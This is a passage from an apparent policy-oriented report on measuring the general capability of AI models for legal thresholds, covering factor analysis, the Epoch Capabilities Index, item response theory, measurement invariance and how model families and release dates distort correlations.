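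The evidence for a separate reasoning factor comes largely from two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it. No other model scored above 1.04. Language modelling forms a separate factor because models trained to follow instructions tended to score lower on it (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). This training presumably moves a model away from pure text prediction. A table without text-prediction tasks, or with only instruction-trained models, might not show a language modelling factor. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also found three factors, but it used the same 29 models.

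Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample and expected a general factor with four group factors below it, based on a theory of human intelligence. Scores on their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, but the planned model failed because it produced negative estimates for two variances, and variances cannot be negative. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor. But a one-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.814 on a fit index for which they required 0.95, and a two-factor model fitted only slightly better.

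They settled on a bifactor model with one group factor, for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. This model met their standard on three of four fit measures. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people. They report a hierarchical omega of 0.94, although the formula above gives about 0.87 from their average loading and correlation, which is also high. But they reached this structure only after others had failed, so it needs confirmation on new data.

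The tests also had a lot in common. Nine of the 12 consisted of questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three composites of factual questions correlated at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac also removed questions on which stronger models did not do better. Both choices would tend to strengthen a general factor, as would the tests' high reliability, which they point out. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

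They called their result "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence", partly because none of the tests involved spatial reasoning. They also took intelligence to involve solving novel problems, whereas a language model may do well because its training covered similar material. They left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or achievement. They also noted that most people use "artificial general intelligence" to mean human-level ability, but a general factor can appear among models at any level.

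Ruan and colleagues used PCA to help predict model performance. They collected 77 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, from 21 families. They list eight benchmarks in the text but seven in the published table. PC1, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together explained about 97%. PC2 emphasised mathematics and programming, and PC3 mainly reflected programming.

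They then used these components to build what they call observational scaling laws. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from training compute, usually within one family of models. Ruan and colleagues split the prediction into two steps, with S for a model's scores on the three components and C for its training compute:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

performance on a new task ≈ h × σ(βS + α)

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. h, β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This method predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

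This is good evidence that component scores carry information beyond the benchmarks that produced them. It also supports the case against relying on compute alone, since the first step needs different constants for each model family. It is weaker evidence about the number of abilities. The researchers kept three components because three gave the most reliable predictions, and a component can improve predictions without being a distinct ability. Kearns argues that even PC1 is largely a proxy for model size.

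### Eight skills, or one capability and "Claudiness"

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 instruction-trained models on 44 tasks, including summarisation, legal questions and dialogue. Most of the open models were small, and the others, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, are now well behind the frontier. The team used principal axis factoring and chose the number of factors by applying Kaiser's rule and requiring the factors to explain 85% of the variance. They rotated the resulting eight factors with varimax and named them with help from language models. The names include general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning.

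The eight factors were fairly stable. Leaving out 30% of the models rotated them by less than 14 degrees on average, and leaving out any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. But some of the factors are weak. The strongest loading on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so that factor explains only about 14% of the variance even in the task most closely tied to it. Because varimax keeps factors uncorrelated, the analysis could not have revealed a general factor above the eight.

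Maimon and colleagues also repeated their analysis with PCA. The two methods ranked models rather differently on corresponding dimensions, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.73. They had ratings for 13 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The average of the eight factor scores correlated with these ratings at 0.73, while an aggregate of the PCA components correlated at only 0.28.

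They take this as evidence for factor analysis, but it is weak evidence about PC1 on its own, because the aggregate combines PC1 with minor components. A plain average of the task scores did better than either method, at 0.86, though they point out that a few tasks produced most of this agreement. PCA's results also changed little when they removed tasks or models. They count this against PCA, but it would be an advantage in a measure with legal consequences.

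Epoch AI described the data in nearly the opposite way. It analyzed the scores behind its Epoch Capabilities Index for benchmarks created since 2023. PC1 explained about half the variance, less than in the earlier studies, but the benchmarks were more varied, ranging from graduate-level science questions to software repair and computer games. All the weights on PC1 were positive, and the twelve largest were between 0.19 and 0.30, so no single benchmark dominated it.

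The second principal component (PC2) was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the remaining components looked like noise. Models with high PC2 scores tended to be strong at operating computers and office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI nicknamed the component "Claudiness". PC2 scores had little relation to overall capability, since GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini both scored near the bottom.

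Epoch AI uses this result to compare two explanations for why PC1 dominates. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability determines performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

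"Claudiness" is slight evidence for the contingent explanation because it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. If one ability governed everything, that emphasis should have made Anthropic's models equally exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats why scores correlate as an open question and suggests that the common factor may largely reflect the length of text a model can reason over coherently.

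The difference matters for a legal threshold. If the deep explanation is right, a high score on a few benchmarks is a good sign of ability on untested tasks. If the contingent explanation is right, the score could stop indicating breadth as soon as some developers specialise.

### Why analysts find one factor or several

The choice of benchmarks probably matters most. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. It treats this partly as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Adding similar tests makes the factor they share more prominent, while adding unusual tasks makes other factors more likely to appear. Neither selection is neutral, because there is no agreed list of all the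 tasks a general-purpose model might do.

The number of factors also depends on the stopping rule. Parallel analysis often keeps one or two, while requiring 85% of the variance to be explained usually keeps more. In the table with four equal correlations, which has only one factor by construction, PC1 explains 70% of the variance, and reaching 85% takes three components. Researchers who want good predictions, as Ruan and colleagues did, have reason to keep a component that someone looking for distinct abilities would discard.

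Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the same structure. An analyst who uses varimax reports separate skills, while one who fits a bifactor model reports a general factor plus smaller ones. Even the three factors that Burnell and colleagues found are compatible with a general factor. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and reasoning correlated with language modelling at 0.22. If one higher factor produced all three correlations, its loading would be almost exactly 1 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling. These values are very uncertain because they come from only 29 models. If they are roughly right, the general factor would be nearly the same as comprehension, and a model's score on it would predict its reasoning poorly.

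## Placing models that took different tests on one scale

PCA and factor analysis start from a full table of scores, or from one with few enough gaps that the missing scores can be estimated. Such a table rarely exists for AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

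The gaps also tend to separate old models from new ones. Epoch AI has published scores on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (much harder problems, some at research level). No model in that table has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Averaging each model's available scores would wrongly rank Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model, above GPT-5. Mixtral scored 74% on GSM8K, the only one of the three it took, while GPT-5 averaged 56%, with 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath.

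Item response theory (IRT) avoids this by jointly estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. It can work even when most of the table is empty, provided that enough models took more than one test to connect the tests.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's public ranking of models, uses this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

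score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ turns the difference between them into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score rises with capability.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI's scale.

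| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models near its difficulty but gives little information about models far above or below it. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow slope.

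Because the curve flattens at both ends, a percentage point there corresponds to a larger difference in capability than it does in the middle. With a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of capability, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes 0.70. A small scoring error on a nearly saturated test can therefore change the capability estimate a lot.

### A scale with no natural zero or unit

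The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the differences between capability and difficulty stay the same. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope doesn't change the predicted scores either. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

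Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences on this scale are meaningful. Ten points are half the gap between those two models, but the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

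A law that set a threshold at 150 would have to name both anchor models and the settings in which they were tested. In the table of mathematics scores, GPT-5 is at exactly 150 with medium reasoning effort but at 149.6 with high effort, even though it did better with high effort on both mathematics benchmarks on which that setting was tested.

### Linking two models that share no test

Suppose that tests X and Y both have a slope of 1, and that only model B took both.

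| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | no score |
| Model B | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Model C | no score | 0.50 |

Model A scored 0.50 on X, so its capability equals the difficulty of X, which we set at 0. Model B scored 0.73 on X, which puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 1. Model B scored 0.27 on Y, which puts it one unit below the difficulty of Y, so Y is at 2. Model C scored 0.50 on Y, so it is also at 2. Model C is therefore two units above model A, though they took no test in common. The formula predicts that model C would score 0.88 on X and model A 0.12 on Y, so a tester could check the result by giving either model the test it hasn't taken.

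The estimates for test Y and for every model that took only Y depend on model B's scores. Suppose a tester's mistake had cut model B's score on X to 0.62. Model B's estimate would drop to 0.5, which would lower the estimated difficulty of Y to 1.5. Model C and every other model that took only Y would then drop by half a unit relative to model A. Their order would stay the same, so the ranking would not reveal the mistake. But if a legal threshold stood at 1.8, model C would fall below it because of a mistake in testing another company's model. A score for model B that was too high on Y, 0.38 instead of 0.27, would have the same effect by making Y look easier than it is.

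Using more linking models reduces the danger. If ten models had taken both tests, a half-unit error for one model would move the Y group by only about a twentieth of a unit. Averaging doesn't help if all ten share the same error, for instance because one laboratory ran test X with too small a token limit.

Links can also be weak when scores fall near the flat ends of the curves. In Epoch AI's table, this is true of most scores from the five models that connect GSM8K with OTIS Mock AIME. They scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. Dozens of other benchmarks provide further links in the full index, so it does not depend on these five models alone.

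### The Rosetta Stone paper

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method behind the ECI. They kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks with consistent settings, and the other scores came from outside testers, whose settings varied. The researchers then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme estimates. The calculation takes a few seconds.

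The results look plausible. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best available capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is about four months of progress at that rate. A rule aimed at "the most advanced models" would have to distinguish between models this close together.

One check compared the predicted scores with the actual ones. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of the predictions, because the fit used the same scores.

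A better check used time horizons, which were not part of the fit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues estimated the relationship between capability and time horizon using about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. The median for single benchmarks was 62%. Six benchmarks did better than the combined score, but each covered at most 13 models. The result is good evidence that the scale captures something beyond the benchmarks themselves, but not that it covers every kind of work, because the time horizons came from software tasks.

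The scale also gives a rough estimate of how fast a compute threshold goes out of date. The training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Estimates from three families of models ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, so the sixfold figure is very uncertain.

The paper openly states its main assumption, that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models showed the reverse, a pattern close to the "Claudiness" component. In a more extreme case from Epoch AI's table, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B and Llama 2 13B scored almost the same on GSM8K, 35% and 34%, yet the index put them 21 points apart, at 84.5 and 105.4. Their other results evidently differed a lot, and a single capability score cannot match all of them.

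Like an average, C measures a model's level of capability and can hide an uneven profile, which appears only in the differences between its predicted and actual scores. C could therefore serve as a legal test for identifying the most advanced models, but not for deciding whether a model has the "significant generality" that makes it general-purpose.

Difficulty estimates are also weak for the newest benchmarks, because when almost every model fails a test, the fit cannot distinguish a hard test from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. They also warn that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

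### The current index

Epoch AI has since changed the method. According to its *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks and has separate versions for software engineering and mathematics. Google DeepMind funded the original paper, but Epoch AI owns the index. Epoch AI also publishes the code, so a regulator could run the calculation itself.

The main change is the use of a Bayesian fit instead of a single best estimate. The fit starts with a very wide range of possible capabilities and difficulties, which the scores then narrow to the plausible ones. Each benchmark also gets its own noise level, so a test with erratic results has less influence. Epoch AI publishes the average of the plausible values as a model's ECI, with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions are right.

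To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts benchmarks on a common range. This excludes models whose scores are nearly all at the flat ends of the curves. The method does not use a model's developer, release date or training compute, which is an advantage for a measure meant to replace compute.

The two anchor models have no interval because the method fixes their scores at 130 and 150. Their measurement errors are instead included in the intervals of all the other models, which show how far each one is from the anchors. If a law depends on whether a new model matches a reference model, that distance is the right thing to measure, as long as the reference model is an anchor. Comparing two models that are not anchors requires the uncertainty of the difference between them, which their published intervals do not give.

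The fit also treats a model's deviations on different benchmarks as unrelated. If a model is unusually good at programming, five programming benchmarks will all overstate its general capability, but the fit counts them as five independent pieces of evidence. The published interval can then be too narrow.

### Benchmark averages and single questions

The ECI differs from standard IRT in using a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its results on single questions, because testers often publish only averages. This let Ho and colleagues include many more benchmarks, but it has two drawbacks.

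One problem is that benchmarks are weighted arbitrarily. MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions enter the fit as one score. If its publisher split it into two similar benchmarks, the same questions would count about twice as much, even if every model's answers were unchanged.

The other drawback is that a benchmark's average may not follow a single S-curve. A test might have half its questions at difficulty −3 and half at +3, each with a slope of 1. A model at −1 would score 45% and a model at +1 would score 55%, since both solve most of the easy questions and few of the hard ones. If all the questions had difficulty 0, the same two models would score 27% and 73%. A single S-curve with a shallow slope can match the first test's scores in the middle of the range, but it would then be wrong further out.

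With results for individual questions, the analyst can estimate each question's difficulty separately and avoid both problems. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this across several benchmarks. It found that a task's estimated difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it, so a position on the scale can be translated into a more meaningful unit, minutes or hours of human work.

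However, estimating thousands of difficulties from a few dozen models is hard. IRT was designed for exams with many candidates and relatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks usually have few models and many questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters using simulated data based on six widely used benchmarks, so the true values were known. It compared four estimation methods in 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and difficulties when there were few models or when the models' capabilities were unevenly spread.

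Both conditions are likely at the frontier, where a handful of companies release models of similar strength and the others trail. A regulator could in principle get a better measure by collecting question-level results, but it would still need results from many models well below the legal threshold to estimate the questions' difficulty properly.

### Adding people, and four abilities

A capability of 2.54 means little to anyone who has not used the model. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab therefore added groups of people to the data behind the Rosetta Stone paper, treating each group as if it were a model. On benchmarks that were mainly technical and scientific, the groups ranked in the expected order.

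| People tested | Capability | Compared with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Top performers | 4.53 | well above GPT-5 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | slightly above GPT-5 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | level with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Average humans | 0.55 | overtaken in late 2022 |

To get this order, the lab had to remove eight of the 38 benchmarks, such as common-sense questions and visual puzzles. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts.

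Missing data is part of the explanation. Most groups had only two to four scores. Average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, while skilled generalists had mostly taken hard scientific ones, so few tests connected the two groups. When the lab filled some of the gaps with guesses, most expert groups moved back above the average humans, who still ranked too high.

The other reason is that the method infers difficulty mostly from the models' results. If models fail a puzzle that nearly all people can solve, the fit treats the puzzle as hard and gives people a lot of credit for solving it. More data would not fix this. Suppose a person beats a model on a visual puzzle and the model beats the person on a chemistry exam. With positive slopes, the first result requires the person to have the higher capability and the second requires the model to have it, so no pair of numbers on a single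 scale can satisfy both.

Multidimensional IRT gives each test-taker several abilities. A later extension of the index has four, and its formula, leaving out an adjustment for guessing, is:

score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − d)

Each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it draws on each ability. The four abilities that emerged were fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and the kind of question answering that older benchmarks test. Leading models were above every human group in science but below the experts on puzzles, which a single scale cannot represent. The four-ability version also predicted held-out scores better than a single scale.

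These four abilities depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the table had scores, and at first, repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of abilities. The analysts then required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and favoured fits in which each new release in a model family improved on the last. All the runs then agreed on what the four abilities were, but four in ten still placed the human groups differently. A developer could fairly object to a legal measure that raised a model's score partly because it was a newer version. Assessing each ability against fixed levels of task demand would avoid having to infer the abilities from the pattern of scores.

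### Governments and developers already use these estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, uses IRT to compare American and Chinese models. To evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted the simplest version of IRT, in which all slopes are equal, to the results of 35 models on individual tasks from 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain, which limits the weighting problem that Ho and colleagues describe.

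DeepSeek V4 scored 800 (± 28 at 95% confidence), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which was sensible given how much the choice affects the estimate.

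How DeepSeek V4 compares with Claude Opus 4.6 also varies by subject, which the overall figure doesn't show. DeepSeek scored slightly higher on all three mathematics benchmarks, but on a test of translating programs into other programming languages it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a separate scale for cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a model released in December 2025, but its cyber capabilities were similar to those of one released in February 2026. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute used the same approach to summarise the cyber capabilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. All three evaluations inform the public and policymakers about how models compare, but none uses the estimate to decide whether a developer has a legal duty.

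Anthropic, the developer of Claude, comes closer to using one for a consequential decision. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation.

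Anthropic built its own version of the ECI to look for such a speed-up, and introduced it with the model Claude Mythos Preview. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its values are not comparable with Epoch AI's because few scores connect the internal results with the public ones. Anthropic found that capability had recently grown between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the two periods. It cautioned that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could change a model's score.

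Even so, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. Based on staff interviews, it attributed the identifiable gains to human research, and in everyday use the model did not seem close to replacing researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not publicly substantiate much of the interview evidence. The index can measure a faster rise in capability but not its cause. The measured acceleration can also be false. When Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to simulated data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

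The index played a similar supporting role for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic put that model at 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and treated it as indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3. It cited the trend as one sign that progress had not accelerated further, but gave most weight to its staff's experience with the model. Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so the values of older models shift slightly. A company can tolerate these shifts in an internal assessment, but a developer whose model is just below a legal threshold would want to know whether a refit could push the model over it.

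A later case suggests how a broad index can miss a specialised advance. According to the blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a model that Anthropic kept for internal use was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. Zvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately didn't train the model in a wide range of general skills.

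Anthropic (2026) recommends that legislation use a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP combined with a minimum level of revenue or research spending. It says only that a capability threshold may make sense over time, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

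## Whether the estimate holds across tests, models and dates

A capability estimate can change when the tests or models behind it change. If a law sets a threshold at 150 and three models score 140, 148 and 152, a new set of benchmarks could change their scores to 143, 151 and 155. The models would keep their order, but the middle one would cross the threshold and its developer would take on new legal duties. The scores could also stay the same even though the new benchmarks test mostly programming and the old ones tested mostly science, in which case a score of 152 would reflect a different mix of abilities.

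An estimate of generality can be stable in how it ranks models, in the scores it gives them, or in what those scores mean. A stable ranking is enough to pick out the ten most advanced models. A fixed numerical threshold also requires stable scores, and inferring from a score that a model is broadly capable requires a stable meaning as well. Researchers have tested stability by changing the benchmarks, models or time period, or by trying to predict scores left out of the fit.

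### Changing the benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Replacing mathematics tests with coding tests would therefore preserve much of the ranking. But if scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.68 rank about one in four pairs of models in opposite orders.

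A combined score averages out some of this disagreement. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, and the lowest correlation is 0.46. Some of this agreement arises because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks.

*One Capability or Many?* tested whether benchmarks of paid work rank models differently from academic ones. It compared four benchmarks that imitate professional tasks or long jobs with software tools to eight that are more academic. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve. Among these, the work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor.

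A factor can also remain stable when tests are removed without anyone knowing what it measures. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six domains of creativity and found a single factor that explained 81.5% of the variance. That figure was 81.4% after the researchers dropped one domain, and the factor was also stable across random subsets of 60 models. They call it a creativity factor. But it is about as dominant as the general factors that others have found in science and mathematics scores, and its stability doesn't show whether it measures creativity or general capability. There is better evidence that creativity is distinct in the fact that the factor still explained 76.8% of the variance after the researchers adjusted for general capability.

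Krakauer found that changing the benchmarks can change the weights. With the original five benchmarks, the programming test HumanEval had a weight of 0.45 on PC1, about the same as the others. With MMLU-Pro added, HumanEval's weight fell to 0.20 and PC1's share of the variance fell from 90% to about 62%. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, compared with 19 for the original five, so the smaller sample may explain the change just as well as the new test does. Either way, a sum that gives programming less than half its former weight measures something different, even if it ranks most models the same.

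### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups of test-takers. Two test-takers with the same ability should then have the same expected score, whichever groups they belong to. In factor analysis, a model's raw score on benchmark j depends on its level f on the factor:

xⱼ = bⱼ + aⱼf + eⱼ

The scores of two groups of models are comparable only if the starting level bⱼ and the loading aⱼ are the same in both. Suppose b is 50 and a is 10 for most models, but fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) on exam-style questions raises b to 55. If two models both have f = 1 and only one has been fine-tuned this way, its expected score would be 65 and the other's would be 60. A threshold of 62 would separate them even though they are equally capable. If fine-tuning also changed the loading, the gap would vary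 with ability and no fixed correction could remove it.

*Position* (2025) argues that if a model is fine-tuned to answer legal questions better, it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence has increased. MMLU covers law among many other subjects, so the paper concludes that nobody can claim measurement invariance for it across models with different fine-tuning. The paper accepts that an MMLU leaderboard can still rank models usefully, but it does not defend the score as a measure of general intelligence.

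*AI Cartography* found a pattern of this kind among open models after separating a general factor from abilities specific to each benchmark. Models with a chat template, a usual sign of training to follow instructions, did better on the ability specific to IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They did worse on the ability specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Two models with the same general factor can therefore score differently on both benchmarks because of how their developers tuned them, though the data are observational and something else about these models might also explain the difference.

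Psychologists usually test for invariance by matching people of equal ability from two groups, then checking whether a question is harder for one group. This is difficult with AI models because it requires a measure of ability that already works in both groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of the same benchmark and had no such measure, because a model's overall performance depends on the language. It therefore checked whether the questions kept the same order of difficulty in every language. It also reports that no earlier systematic test of language-model benchmarks for invariance across languages was known. The EU has 24 official languages, so a regulator that tested only in English would be assuming that the result held for the other 23.

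### Related models are not independent observations

Developers build most new models from existing ones. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs the resulting family trees of language models by comparing the words that models produce in the same contexts, much as a geneticist compares variants of the same genes. The method recovers known relationships between models.

Models can be related because a company updated a model or distilled it into a smaller one, or because outside developers fine-tuned an open model, merged it with another or compressed it. Related models tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so testing twenty of them provides much less information than testing twenty models built separately. Counting each one as separate evidence is a mistake that *AI Cartography* calls pseudo-replication. It inflates the sample and pulls the estimated factors towards whatever distinguishes the largest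 families.

Biologists have the same problem with related species. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) explains that a set of related species contains fewer independent observations than species, and in extreme cases only one. For an average across families of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of independent observations:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between members of the same family. With 600 models in 30 families of 20 and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of models is 37. A researcher who treated all 600 as independent would report a margin of error about a quarter of the correct size.

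*CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models from 23 families and resampled whole families to calculate margins of error. When it tested predictions, it left out one whole family at a time. Otherwise the method could have predicted a model's scores from those of a near-copy, and the test would have shown little about how well it predicts scores for a model from a new family.

### Six possible structures for one leaderboard

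*AI Cartography* is the largest study of how well a general factor holds up. It covers more than 4,000 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and six benchmarks, and it compares six factor structures. It uses answers to individual questions and repeats the analysis on many random samples of them, so its results do not depend on a particular selection of questions.

| Structure | Misfit to the correlations | Error on held-out answers |
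|---|---|---|
| A separate, uncorrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Bifactor: a general factor plus uncorrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Correlated bifactor: the same, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.32 |

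Lower is better in both columns. The correlated bifactor model fitted the correlations best but predicted held-out answers poorly, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise. The researchers used it only to see how close a very flexible model could get, and preferred the ordinary bifactor model. The ordinary model's error of 0.21 was only modestly better than the 0.23 for a single general factor. Bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and nobody has established whether they do so for language models.

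The general factor was stable across samples of questions, but the benchmark abilities were harder to interpret. Flexible models still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random. Questions from different benchmarks also had more in common than any of the six structures could explain. A benchmark's name is therefore only a rough guide to what its questions share apart from the general factor.

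The researchers then estimated each model's general factor while adjusting for its size, training and contributor (roughly, who submitted it). The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original leaderboard, so the broad order stayed similar. However, only one of the about 40 models in the original top 1% remained there after the adjustment. Of the models in the original bottom 1%, 64% remained there.

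Some of this reordering may come from the adjustment itself, which uses facts about a model as well as its answers. Two models with identical answers could therefore get different estimates, which would be hard to defend in a legal measure. The leaderboard also contains only open models, many of them closely related, and the order at the top of such a list is bound to be fragile. Even so, the result suggests that the AI Act's comparison with "the most advanced models" may be unreliable, because it depends on the top of the ranking.

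### How release dates inflate correlations

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so the range of release dates in a table affects how strong the general factor looks. Suppose that scores on any two benchmarks correlate at only 0.3 among models released at the same time, and that scores on all benchmarks also rise steadily with release date. If release date accounts for a share d of the variance on each benchmark, the correlation across the whole table is:

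r = d + (1 − d) × 0.3

The variance due to a steady trend grows with the square of the date range, so d rises quickly as the range widens. With four benchmarks, the results are:

| Range of release dates | Share of variance due to date | Correlation | Variance explained by PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All released together | 0% | 0.30 | 48% |
| Moderate | 50% | 0.65 | 74% |
| Twice as wide | 80% | 0.86 | 90% |

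In the widest table, the first principal component (PC1) looks like strong evidence for a single ability, but models of the same age perform no more consistently across benchmarks than before.

Epoch AI warns that its own correlations can be higher when the models compared were released years apart. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Its Fiction.liveBench data cover only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that some of them can rank differently on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's capability index excludes models released before 2023 because data on them are sparse, and this exclusion also limits the effect.

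*One Capability or Many?* found that release date explained about half the variation in recent models' scores on the first factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a fall of 14.9 percentage points. The study had predicted a fall of at least 15 points and reports the prediction as failed.

The trend reflects real gains in capability, and it helps a regulator tell a 2026 model from a 2023 one. But the Act compares a model with the most advanced models, so the differences between models released around the same time matter most.

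### The rise and fall of G

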